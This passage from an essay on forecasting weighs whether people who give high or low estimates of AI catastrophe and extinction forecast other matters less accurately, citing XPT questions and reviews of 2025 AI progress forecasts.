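Accuracy across all 38 questions was unrelated to long-run risk estimates. If gloom generally distorted the judgement of people with high estimates, they should have been less accurate than the others, and they weren't. Complacency doesn't seem to have generally distorted the judgement of people with low estimates either. But these participants took no anxiety test, and a distortion could affect extinction estimates without affecting forecasts of hydrogen prices, particularly if people rely more on feelings where they have less data.

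A more recent group of forecasters gives some evidence about whether worried people exaggerate what AI can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, who tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much AI would matter to the public. If fear had made them overrate AI's abilities, their benchmark forecasts should have been too high. They may have overestimated how soon other people would share their concern.

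More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, that result alone would favour the experts by a factor of nine on how fast AI advances. It would be much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI kills people, because the sceptics in the institute's later project expected powerful AI this century and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely.
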